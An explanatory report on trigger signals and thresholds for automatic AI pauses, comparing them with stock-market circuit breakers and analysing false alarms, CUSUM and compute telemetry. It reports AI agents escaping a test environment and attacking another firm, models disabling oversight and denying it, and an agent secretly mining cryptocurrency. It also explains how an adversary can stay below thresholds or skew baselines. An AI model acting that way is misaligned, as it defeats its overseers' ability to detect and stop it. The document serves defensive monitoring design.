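# Observable signals that could trigger an automatic pause of AI computing or services

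## What a trigger for an automatic AI pause has to do

An automatic pause of AI is a temporary stop or slowdown of AI computing or services that begins without a new human decision when a measurement crosses a value that people chose beforehand. The measurement is the trigger signal, and the value is its threshold. No such pause is in force across AI companies. Interest in the idea grew in 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment in July and attacked the systems of another firm, Hugging Face. Stock exchanges have used automatic halts for decades, and several proposals for AI borrow their term, "circuit breaker".

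Computing power is the capacity of chips to carry out calculations, and the largest AI models run on thousands of chips in data centres. A company that runs a model there usually sells access to it through an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to the model. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out tasks over many steps. Chips, APIs and agents all produce records of their operation, known as telemetry, such as how busy a chip is, how many requests an account sends and which commands an agent runs. Many of the candidate trigger signals for AI would come from telemetry.

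### How a price stops a market

US exchanges run two kinds of automatic halt. One covers the whole market and depends only on the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of about 500 large American companies. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a US government page for investors, each day the exchanges calculate the levels 7, 13 and 20 per cent below the index's previous close. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent at any time stops it for the rest of the day.

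According to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), the 7 and 13 per cent levels can each trigger only once a day. If the index recovers after a 7 per cent halt and then drops back through the same level, trading continues unless the fall reaches 13 per cent.

Exchanges report their trades to two central data services, the securities information processors, which merge the reports and publish them. The index is calculated from the share prices of its member companies. When a listing exchange determines that the index has fallen to one of the day's trigger levels, the processors send out a halt message. Each exchange stops trading when it receives the message, without anyone there considering whether a halt is wise. CTA Plan's *SIP Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Overview* describes the exchanges' responses to the message in nearly identical terms.

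The other kind of halt applies to single stocks. The exchanges proposed it in 2011, in response to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the prices of many shares swung violently within minutes. Here the reference value moves during the day. Under the LULD Plan (the letters stand for "limit up, limit down"), the processors take the average price of eligible trades over the previous five minutes. They replace the old reference price only after 30 seconds, and only if the new average differs from it by at least 1 per cent. Around the reference price they then calculate an upper and a lower band:

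price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

For a company in the S&P 500 whose shares cost more than $3, the bands are 5% above and below the reference price for most of the day, so a reference price of $25 gives bands at $23.75 and $26.25. No trade may take place outside them. When the lowest offer to sell drops to the lower band, or the highest bid rises to the upper band, the stock enters a "limit state". If buyers and sellers fill or cancel all the orders at that price within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise the stock's listing exchange declares a five-minute pause.

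The exchange has no discretion in that last step. *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), in which the SEC, the US market regulator, approved the latest change to the plan, says that the exchange "must" declare the pause. The same sentence says that it "may" declare one in a related situation, where one side of the market has moved outside the bands but no limit state exists. The rulebook therefore contains both an automatic pause and a discretionary one.

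Price works unusually well as a trigger. Each stock has one price and the market has one index, and both are public and update continuously during trading hours. They are also expensive to move. Anyone who tried to force a pause by offering shares 5 per cent below the going rate would have to be ready to sell at that price, and other traders would be happy to buy. As a further safeguard, a single order smaller than a round lot, the standard trading unit, cannot put a stock into a limit state, according to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*. To push the whole index down by 7 per cent, a manipulator would have to move the shares of many large companies at once. Price is also directly connected to the harm. Market-wide halts exist for falls so steep that the market may run out of willing buyers, and a steep fall is part of that process, so exchanges don't have to infer the trouble from a distant symptom.

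Even so, price is an imperfect signal. Shares sometimes lose a fifth of their value for good reason, and a price band cannot distinguish such a fall from one caused by a typing error. In Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), a filing about new overnight trading hours, the exchanges accept that the bands may hold back legitimate price moves. They also worry that a closing price can be out of date by the evening if a company has published news since the close, so the overnight bands start from two reference prices, the official close and a trade from around 7:45 p.m.

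No published figure tracks the danger that AI systems pose at a given moment, and there is no agreement on what such a figure would count. Proposals for AI circuit breakers therefore tend to list several signals. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes slowing or halting large populations of agents that trade services with one another when transactions between them multiply rapidly, when one group takes an abnormal share of resources, or when the network produces new tools at an unusual rate. The response would start with higher transaction costs and limits on requests, and could go as far as pausing all non-essential agent activity. The proposal gives no threshold for any of these signals, and it assumes an enclosed market where every agent has a registered identity and every transaction goes into a log that nobody can alter. Unlike stock exchanges,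 which have records of roughly that quality, the open internet has no such log.

The same gap appears in emergency planning. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends circuit breakers for accidental loss of control, for example when many AI systems interact faster than people can supervise them. It prefers escalating measures that people authorise when an AI system deliberately works to undermine human control. The paper does not cover detection and verification, and holds that the response should still function where detection works badly. That aim is reasonable for measures that people order, but much harder to accept for a circuit breaker, because it acts on its measurement alone.

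### Signal, decision and mechanism

An automatic pause depends on a signal that something is wrong, a decision to stop, and a mechanism that does the stopping, and each can fail separately. Public debate tends to group all three under the term "kill switch". Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, makes similar distinctions for law, arguing that a legal system has to settle what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. Perez also argues that talk of a switch makes a problem of authority and evidence look like an engineering problem.

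An escalator accident shows why it matters to separate the signal, the decision and the mechanism. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. The danger was in plain sight and the stop button was marked, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The signal and the mechanism were both present, but nobody had made the decision to stop the escalator. An automatic pause moves that decision to an earlier date, when somebody writes the rule.

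In June 2026, by contrast, the US Commerce Department did make a decision. Three days after the public release, it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models. The mechanism was too coarse to carry out the order, because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards as the signal, and Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and already known. Perez observes that the two sides disagreed about what evidence should justify a stop.

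The exchanges' new overnight rules, which they expect to start on 6 December 2026, separate the signal from the decision to pause in a more orderly way. Trading centres will have to prevent trades more than 20 per cent beyond the reference prices, with wider bands for some securities. A price at its band is the same type of signal as in daytime trading, but the SEC order makes clear that it will not pause a stock automatically overnight. The listing exchange will decide whether to call a halt.

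Lawmakers have so far focused mostly on the mechanism for halting AI systems. The EU's AI Act requires that a person be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system with a stop button or similar control, but Perez finds no rule in it on who may order the halt or what evidence they need. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products.

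The mechanism is also the part that engineers understand best, at least while an AI system stays where its operator put it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutdown relatively straightforward if the systems are confined to data centres. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, says that a local cut-off can be as simple as pulling out a cable, but a worldwide one is close to impossible. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests in the same article that each data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop working without it. This would be a powerful mechanism, but it would leave open what the authorities should have to observe before they withhold the message.

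### How much a pause stops

A pause can be partial. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, sorts the possible interventions into levels, from the chips and buildings an AI system needs up to the software and communications links it acts through. The owner of each level is whoever has technical control of the switch there, which may be a different company from the one that developed the model. Each level also allows narrow and broad actions. On the network, an operator can block one internet address or cut the connections between many. In the physical infrastructure, an operator can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre.

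Products for narrow pauses already exist. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June was broader because it cut off all their users, though the company's other services could continue. Disconnecting a data centre would be broader still in one respect, because it would also halt any unrelated work on the same machines.

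The right level depends on the emergency. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest blocking the person's internet address or restricting API access. Stopping an agent that has escaped from its environment without its operator noticing may require several broader measures at once, and coordination between those who control them. Whoever orders a shutdown has to know where the incident comes from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked.

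An automatic pause would require people to settle most of those questions in advance, so the signal also needs to identify what to pause. A stock's price is tied to a ticker symbol, so a price alarm identifies which stock to halt. A sudden rise in total AI activity across a country would not identify which systems to pause. It could justify only a very broad pause or a search for the source, and a search takes time and judgement.

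### Four tests for a signal

A trigger signal for AI has to be measurable, timely, hard to spoof and unlikely to cause false alarms. A signal is measurable if someone can calculate it from existing data, using a method that different people would apply in the same way. Otherwise there is no definite value to compare with the threshold, and an automatic pause would only replace arguments about whether to pause with arguments about the reading.

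A trigger is timely if its detection delay, the time between the start of an emergency and the alarm, is shorter than the time the harm takes to unfold. If an accurate signal comes too late, the pause happens after the damage, when it may still help an investigation but prevents little.

Spoofing is making a signal look normal during an emergency, or abnormal when there is none. If a signal is easy to spoof, anyone who gains from starting or avoiding a pause can control it. In a stock market that would be a trader, while with AI it could be a company, an attacker or the AI system itself. Perez contrasts Volkswagen, where managers and engineers arranged for diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests, with a capable AI agent, which might falsify the evidence on its own. In experiments, models have switched off their oversight mechanisms and then denied it. The situations were artificial, so the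 experiments show that this behaviour is possible but not that it is common.

If a signal often sets off an alarm when there is no emergency, its operators will raise the threshold or disconnect the trigger. Until they do, each false alarm interrupts people who rely on the service. The interruption can last weeks. Anthropic maintained that nobody had shown any harm from the models it withdrew on 12 June 2026, but the public one did not return worldwide until 1 July.

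## Setting a threshold for a single signal

For almost any signal, readings during normal operation overlap with readings during emergencies. A harmless surge in workload can raise a reading, and an emergency can begin while readings are still in the normal range. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more emergencies but causes more false alarms.

### The trade between false alarms and missed emergencies

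Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The horizontal axis shows the false-alarm rate, the share of normal checks that set off an alarm, and the vertical axis shows the detection rate, the share of emergencies that do. Each threshold is one point on the curve. A very high threshold puts the point in the bottom left corner, where nothing sets off an alarm. As the threshold drops, the point moves up and to the right until it reaches the top right corner, where everything does. An uninformative signal gives a straight diagonal line between these corners, while a good signal gives a curve that climbs steeply at first. Changing the threshold only moves the point along the curve, so an operator who wants more detections at the same false-alarm rate needs a better signal.

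Suppose an operator checks a signal every hour, or 8,760 times a year, and a real emergency comes once in ten years. Normal readings follow a bell curve, and in an emergency the whole curve shifts upwards by 4.4 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical size of the random variation in the readings). If each emergency falls within a single check, four possible thresholds give these results:

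| Threshold (standard deviations above normal) | False alarms | Emergencies caught | False pauses a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 1 in 100 checks | 98% | 88 | 0.1% |
| 3.1 | 1 in 1,000 checks | 90% | 8.8 | 1% |
| 3.7 | 1 in 10,000 checks | 74% | 0.9 | 8% |
| 4.3 | 1 in 100,000 checks | 54% | 0.09 | 38% |

### Why most alarms are false

At a threshold of 3.1 the signal sounds excellent, with a false alarm in only 0.1 per cent of checks and 90 per cent of emergencies caught. But 0.1 per cent of 8,760 checks is about 8.8 false pauses a year, or 88 in a decade, and in the same decade the signal catches 0.9 real emergencies on average. Only about 1 per cent of its alarms are real. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in general form:

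share of alarms that are real = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate per check (1 in 87,600), d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. For half the alarms to be real, false alarms must be as rare as correct ones, at 0.09 a year. The false-alarm rate must therefore fall to about 1 in 100,000 checks, with detection still at 90 per cent. Raising the threshold alone cannot achieve this, because it also lowers detection, as the last row of the table shows.

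When people judge an alarm, they tend to overlook how often the event it detects actually occurs, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) examines its consequences for software that detects intrusions on a computer network. In its example, a network produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. If the software detects every intrusion and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, only 66 per cent of its alarms are real. Cutting detection to 70 per cent lowers that share only to 58 per cent, but raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 lowers it to about 2 per cent. The false-alarm rate therefore matters far more than the detection rate. The paper also cites studies of industrial plants which suggest that most operators lose faith in an alarm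 well before half its alerts are false.

A false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to a single check, a whole task or a whole network. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that a monitor with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate per check has a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a task with ten independent checks. Similarly, if the operator in the example monitored 100 data centres separately, it would see about 880 false pauses a year across the network.

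Summary scores for detectors can hide this problem. A common one, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Gao tested a monitor that uses an AI agent's internal activity to predict whether the agent will follow malicious instructions planted in the data it receives. The area was 0.92, where 1 is perfect, but at a threshold meant to allow 5 per cent false alarms, the monitor caught none of 38 dangerous cases. Gao regards 38 cases as slightly too few for a firm result, but such a gap can arise with any detector because the area averages over the whole curve, while a trigger for rare emergencies uses only the far left edge, where false alarms are rare.

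Thresholds are also difficult to set for signals with few possible values. *PrefixGuard* (2026) tested warnings of failure in AI agents, with thresholds set for a 10 per cent false-alarm rate. 25 of the 48 runs produced no alerts, because normal tasks had reached the highest risk level so often that the threshold had to be set above it. A trigger based on a five-step severity scale could fail to fire for the same reason.

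### When a pause is worth its cost

A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 may still be acceptable if pauses are cheap enough. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, C the cost of a needless pause, and L the loss that a timely pause prevents, after subtracting what the pause itself costs. On average, pausing gains p × L and wastes (1 − p) × C. It is worth its cost when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L)

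*Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) applies this rule to flood warnings. For extreme floods, it counts a missed event as four times as bad as a false alarm, so forecasters should warn once the probability reaches 20 per cent. The ratio is a value judgement, which the paper justifies by consultation with the community.

The probability p depends on the base rate and on the strength of the evidence. Statisticians measure that strength by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is in an emergency than in a normal hour. In the hourly example an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.001 = 900. Multiplying it by the odds of an emergency before the alarm gives the odds afterwards, so the rule becomes:

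pause if likelihood ratio > ((1 − b) / b) × (C / L)

The odds of an emergency in a given hour are about 1 to 87,600 before the alarm and about 1 to 97 after it. Pausing on this alarm is therefore justified only if a timely pause prevents more than 97 times as much harm as a needless pause causes.

The same alarm can justify pausing for an hour but not for a day. Suppose a timely pause would prevent a net loss of $500 million, and a needless pause costs $1 million if it lasts an hour and $24 million if it lasts a day. With the threshold at 3.1, hour-long pauses would prevent an average of $45 million a year in losses, and the needless ones would cost $8.8 million a year. Day-long pauses would prevent the same losses, but the needless ones would cost about $210 million a year.

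The operator finds the best threshold by applying the rule to the weakest reading that would start a pause, which is one exactly at the threshold. The likelihood ratio of that reading equals the slope of the ROC curve at that point. With these costs, the slope should be about 175 for the hour-long pause and 4,200 for the day-long one. In the bell-curve example, the threshold for the hour-long pause is then 3.4 standard deviations, where the signal catches 84 per cent of emergencies and causes 3.3 false pauses a year. The threshold for the day-long pause is 4.1 standard deviations, where the signal causes a false pause about once in five years but catches only 61 per cent of emergencies.

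Earthquake warning has the same structure, and like an automatic pause it leaves no time for a person to approve the alarm. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) simulates a user whose preventable damage costs 100 times as much as the protective action. This user did best by acting on weak evidence. Acting whenever the chance of damaging shaking reached 5 per cent cut the user's losses by 80 per cent, although 79 per cent of the alerts were false. Waiting for a 50 per cent chance cut them by only 28 per cent. Ducking under a desk takes seconds, so people can tolerate many false alerts. An emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs more than $250 million, and Minson and colleagues doubt that earthquake alerts justify one.

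The argument for short AI pauses holds only if the service can restart without losing work or harming those who rely on it. The Alan Turing Institute's *Runtime Monitoring and Circuit Breakers* warns that false alarms can do more harm than the faults they are meant to prevent, especially in time-sensitive applications. The argument also requires somebody to use the hour to find out what happened, and to extend the pause if the emergency is real. Otherwise the harm resumes when the hour ends, and L is much smaller than the calculation assumed.

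A standard shortcut is to choose the threshold that maximises Youden's index, which is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* points out that this shortcut fixes the relative weight of the two errors without anyone having chosen it. If an emergency occurs in one check out of 87,600, maximising the index means treating a missed emergency as about 87,600 times as bad as a needless pause. In the bell-curve example, the resulting threshold would cause about 126 false pauses a year.

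The cost rule no longer helps set a threshold when the possible loss is enormous. If pausing for an hour costs $1 million and a timely pause prevents more than about $88 billion in losses, the base rate alone justifies pausing every hour, whether or not there is an alarm. The dispute is then over whether to run the systems at all, which choosing a threshold can't settle.

### Slow drift and the CUSUM test

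A threshold on single readings works best for sudden jumps. If a signal moves up a little and stays there, each reading may look normal even though the series as a whole does not. A moving baseline makes such shifts even harder to detect, because it follows the drift. For example, the bands that limit single-stock prices are centred on a recent average price, so a slow enough slide never reaches them.

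The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, deals with small shifts by adding up weak evidence over many readings. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe the general method. For a shift of one standard deviation it works as follows:

1. Express each new reading as its distance from the normal average, in standard deviations.
2. Subtract half the shift that the test is meant to detect, here 0.5.
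3. Add the result to a running total, and reset the total to zero if it becomes negative.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

For example, if the total starts at zero, readings of 0.2, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.8 bring it to 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.6 in turn. While conditions are normal, the amount added averages −0.5 an hour, so the total stays near zero. After the shift, the amount added averages +0.5 an hour and the total climbs. For a shift of another size, the operator also multiplies the result of step 2 by that size.

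Setting the threshold at the natural logarithm of the desired time between false alarms gives a simple approximation:

average delay ≈ ln(time between false alarms) / (shift² / 2)

The shift is in standard deviations, and both times are in numbers of checks. If the operator accepts one false alarm in ten years, or 87,600 hourly checks, the logarithm is 11.4. A shift of one standard deviation then takes about 23 hours to detect, and a shift of half a standard deviation takes about four days. A threshold on single readings with the same false-alarm rate would take 68 days on average to detect the larger shift and more than a year to detect the smaller one. Allowing only one false alarm in a hundred years would add less than five hours to the 23-hour detection time.

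A lower threshold still shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. In a simulated example from Xie and colleagues, the average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 readings, which is too little to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, the test raised the alarm 60 readings after the change. A threshold of 1 would have caught the change sooner, but it had already caused a false alarm at reading 112. This was a single lucky run, and a shift that small usually takes much longer to detect.

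The formula assumes independent readings and a sudden, lasting shift of a known size. A gradual drift takes longer to detect because it starts small. Demand for AI services also follows the working day and grows from month to month, and CUSUM would add up that ordinary growth just as it would a sign of danger. The operator has to remove daily patterns and expected growth from the data before applying CUSUM, and people can disagree about how much growth to expect.

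### Calibration without past emergencies

All these calculations need a base rate and a detection rate, which operators usually estimate from past events. A flood forecaster, for example, can check a threshold against decades of river levels. If a type of emergency has never happened, there are no past readings to show how high the signal would rise, and the base rate is hard to estimate. Ten years without an emergency are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with any rate from zero to about three per decade. The record would be an even weaker guide if AI systems changed substantially during those years.

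Data on near misses could fill part of the gap. Established high-risk industries collect it systematically, but Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, find no widely adopted system for this in AI. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. That suggests automated monitors would often miss emergencies, even when the type of failure is familiar.

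An operator can also run the trigger in silent mode, recording when it would have started a pause without starting one. This gives a direct estimate of the false-alarm rate if somebody investigates each alarm, but low rates take a long time to estimate. By a formula that Gao uses, an operator needs at least 59 independent normal cases to set a threshold with 95 per cent confidence that its false-alarm rate is no higher than 5 per cent. With hourly checks, the same formula gives about four months of readings for a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 34 years for 1 in 100,000. Watching many similar sites at once would shorten the wait, but only if their false alarms are independent.

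The estimate also holds only while normal use stays the same. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a text-comparison guardrail for AI agents. Its threshold produced no false alarms in 192 calibration cases for either of two models. On new kinds of legitimate task, the same threshold gave false alarms in 7.8 per cent of cases for one model and 35.9 per cent for the other. For the first model, it also detected only 1 of 19 real problems, while a looser threshold had detected 11. An operator would have to repeat the silent run after any large change in how people use the service, and the run would still provide no data on emergencies.

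Simulated emergencies can be used to estimate the detection rate, but only for the scenarios that someone thought to simulate. Minson and colleagues also had little data, because strong earthquakes are rare, so they simulated 480,000 years of earthquakes in California using measured relationships between the size of earthquakes, their frequency and the shaking they cause. Nobody has comparable measurements for AI emergencies, so running many simulations would mostly reproduce their designers' assumptions.

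Companies still use such tests. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to get past the monitors. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI has acknowledged that without more targeted tests of this type, it cannot yet confidently measure how many cases its monitoring misses in open-ended real-world traffic.

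An operator can run a drill by feeding in a false reading and letting the pause happen. The drill measures how long the stop takes, whether the service restarts cleanly and what the interruption costs. The measured cost can then be used as C in the cost rule. But because the operator chose the reading, the drill provides no evidence that a real emergency would produce a similar one.

### Behaviour just below the threshold

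Anyone who knows the threshold can try to stay under it. This does little harm in a stock market that halts trading when prices fall 7 per cent, because staying under the threshold still keeps the fall below 7 per cent. With AI, staying under the threshold may only slow the harm, since an agent that copies confidential files at nine tenths of the permitted speed still gets all of them.

CUSUM makes evasion harder because small excesses add up, but it does not prevent it. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) analyses an attacker who knows the detector's permitted false alarm rate and chooses the size of the shift accordingly. The average detection delay can then grow in proportion to the time between false alarms, rather than to its logarithm. In the hourly example, with one false alarm in ten years, a shift of a hundredth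 of a standard deviation would escape detection for more than two years on average. The damage the attacker can do in that time depends on how closely the signal follows the harm. If harm rises and falls with the signal, such a small shift does little damage each hour.

An attacker may also manipulate the baseline. Axelsson notes that someone can gradually teach a detector of unusual behaviour to treat illegitimate activity as ordinary. A silent run is an obvious opportunity for this, because activity during it helps to define what is normal. Keeping the exact threshold secret or requiring several different signals to agree would make both tactics harder. But if the threshold were secret, a company whose service was automatically paused could not check whether the reading had really crossed it.

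## Unusual use of computing power

AI models need chips both to train and to run, so a large training run or a sudden growth in the number of agents should show up as extra use of computing power. Companies already measure that use for purposes such as billing and planning their electricity supply. The readings are easy to compare with a threshold, but it is hard to tell from them why use has gone up.

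### What operators and outsiders can measure

Nvidia's chips have built-in counters for power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of these counters once a second without measurably slowing the chips. The company that runs the machines can do the same.

A cluster is a large group of machines that share work. Its job scheduler assigns each job to particular chips and logs who started the job, when, and on how many chips. The log is immediate and specific, but it covers only work that passes through the scheduler.

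Billing data is a slower signal of unusual computing use. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers customers a tool that looks for unusual spending. It runs about three times a day on data that can be 24 hours old, and it needs ten days of history before it can assess a newly used service. In November 2025, AWS announced that the tool could compare rolling 24-hour periods, which removed one source of delay (AWS, 2025). The tool does not cover models that other firms sell through AWS, such as Anthropic's Claude, so it would not detect a thief running Claude on a stolen account. The customer would need a separate budget alert for that.

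Traffic between chips could reveal how they divide up a job, but it is hard to tap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes tapping individual chips as very difficult, partly because their links carry terabytes per second. Taps are easier to install on the links between servers, which carry about 100 gigabytes per second and have more open designs, but these taps reveal less. Encryption could hide the content in either place. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would instead capture everything that enters or leaves a data centre.

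An outsider can also measure electricity use without relying on the operator's chips or software. An inspector could clamp a meter to a power cable at an existing site and protect the meter against tampering.

### Telling training from serving users

In each step of training, the chips process a batch of data (the forward pass), calculate how the model should change (the backward pass) and then update it. Serving users needs only the forward pass. Because the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, training uses roughly three times as much energy as serving for the same amount of text. When many chips train one model together, they also have to stop calculating to exchange results, so their power draw falls and rises again about once a second. Users' requests arrive irregularly, so serving them usually produces no such rhythm.

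Three studies from 2026 used these differences to recognise training. Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on chip counters. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a fast current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*). Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a whole site's power meter and searched its readings for the one-second rhythm, tracking it as it drifted (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*).

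| Study | Data | Main result | Result against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 98.2% classified correctly | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 five-second recordings of one chip | 97% classified correctly | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power readings of a site | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | 27% of five-minute periods detected, but 87% of day-long runs |

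The chip-counter study covers the widest range of hardware. It found training on several chips easier to recognise than training on one, with a detection rate of at least 99.6 per cent even when the researchers disguised the work. Rahman and Tajdari credit this partly to the traffic patterns between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) had expressed doubt that traffic within a server would distinguish training from serving, since both divide work among chips.

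The result for a site's power meter is less certain because nobody has yet tested the method on a real data centre. The method also needs an unusually fast meter, as detection still worked at two readings a second but fell to 33 per cent at one. An ordinary billing meter, which typically records a total every 15 or 30 minutes, would not show the rhythm at all.

Even at these accuracies, frequent checks would produce many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier misclassified other work as training 3.06 per cent of the time. At that rate, a check every 30 seconds would cause about 88 false alarms a day on a single chip that is never used for training.

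Kimpson and colleagues reduced false alarms by adding up evidence over many periods, much as CUSUM does. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per five-minute period would mean about three false alarms a day at each site. Their cumulative test raised three in 2,000 simulated days. But it took longer to detect runs, flagging 44 per cent of the best-disguised ones within an hour and 87 per cent within a day. The method may perform worse in practice than in the simulation, because some harmless work has a similar rhythm. Servers that only read users' prompts, or that evaluate a model in bulk, may repeat the same cycle of calculation and transfer, and a chip's power management can produce a slower cycle.

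AI companies train models all the time, so even a perfect classifier would work as a trigger only where training is forbidden or must be declared. It would also miss an agent that misbehaves while serving users, because the chips would be doing the type of work they were supposed to do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the difference between training and serving users, which a classifier relies on, may fade as models do more of their computing while in use.

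### What an abnormal reading could mean

If a cluster's use jumps overnight, the company may have started an undeclared training run, a thief may have taken over a customer's account, or an agent may have launched far more work than anyone requested. The jump may also come from the popularity of a new product.

Popular products have caused several surges in demand for computing power. According to ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026), demand for the Chinese model Kimi K3 nearly reached the capacity of its developer, Moonshot AI, within 48 hours in July 2026, and the company suspended new subscriptions. Osmonbekov's *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the same with its $200-a-month plan in September, a week after launching its model Astra. OpenAI had also stopped sign-ups for a cheaper plan in November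 2023, after its developer conference caused a similar surge.

In both 2026 cases, the company turned away new customers but continued to serve existing ones. An automatic pause based on total use could have cut off everyone when demand was highest. Raising the threshold before a planned launch would avoid some of these false alarms, but it would also make unusual use easiest to hide during launch week. It also assumes that companies can predict demand, which an analyst told the Associated Press Moonshot had probably failed to do.

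A runaway agent job may barely change a cluster's total use of computing power. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes one during the training of ROME, an AI agent, on Alibaba's cloud. The agent was practising tasks that involved writing and running code, and it diverted some of the training chips to mining cryptocurrency without being told to. The researchers' first warning was a burst of alerts from a firewall, software that checks network traffic. They suspected a wrong setting or an outside break-in until they matched the times of the alerts with the agent's logs and found that its own commands had caused the traffic. The chips were already set aside for the project, so the mining took computing power from training and need not have raised the cluster's overall use.

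### A hidden job in a large cluster

A small job is difficult to find in a total even when it does add to it. Suppose a cluster's daily use varies by 3 per cent (one standard deviation) and a hidden job takes 1 per cent. The job shifts the total by a third of a standard deviation. If the operator accepts one false alarm per 1,000 days, the delay formula for CUSUM gives:

average delay ≈ ln(1,000) / ((1/3)² / 2) = 6.91 / 0.0556 ≈ 124 days

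In a cluster of 100,000 chips, a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test would take four months to detect a job using 1,000 of them. A threshold on single daily readings would take almost a year. A job using 3,000 chips would shift the total by a full standard deviation, and CUSUM would detect it in about two weeks.

CUSUM would also add up the ordinary growth of AI services, which could hide a job this small. Osmonbekov reports that OpenAI's available computing power grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If that growth was steady, it came to about 0.3 per cent a day. Ordinary growth would then add as much as the hidden job every three or four days, so a slightly wrong growth forecast could conceal the job or cause a false alarm.

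Monitoring smaller parts of the cluster can reveal a job sooner. If the operator divided the cluster into ten equal parts whose use varied independently, CUSUM would take about 17 days to detect a job confined to one part, with the same number of false alarms overall. Spreading the job evenly over all ten parts would remove this advantage.

Checking every job against a list of authorised jobs avoids the statistical problem of detecting a job from total computing use, which varies daily. The scheduler looks up each new job, and one without an entry can raise an alarm within seconds, however small it is. False alarms would come mainly from clerical errors, such as an engineer forgetting to register an experiment. The alarm also identifies the job, so the operator can hold it back and leave the rest of the cluster running.

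The list shows which jobs have permission but not what they do once they start. ROME's mining took place during training that the researchers had started, so a list would probably have raised no alarm. A company could also try to hide a training run from a regulator by adding it to its own list under a harmless description. The regulator would then have to compare the description with the job's telemetry, and a workload classifier would help with that.

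Electricity provides only a loose check on the amount of work. The energy that a calculation needs depends on the format of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An inspector has to accept any electricity total that an honest but wasteful operator could have produced. An operator who does the declared work efficiently can spend the difference on hidden work, up to this limit:

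hidden operations = (declared operations × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) + uncertainty in overhead energy) / lowest energy per hidden operation

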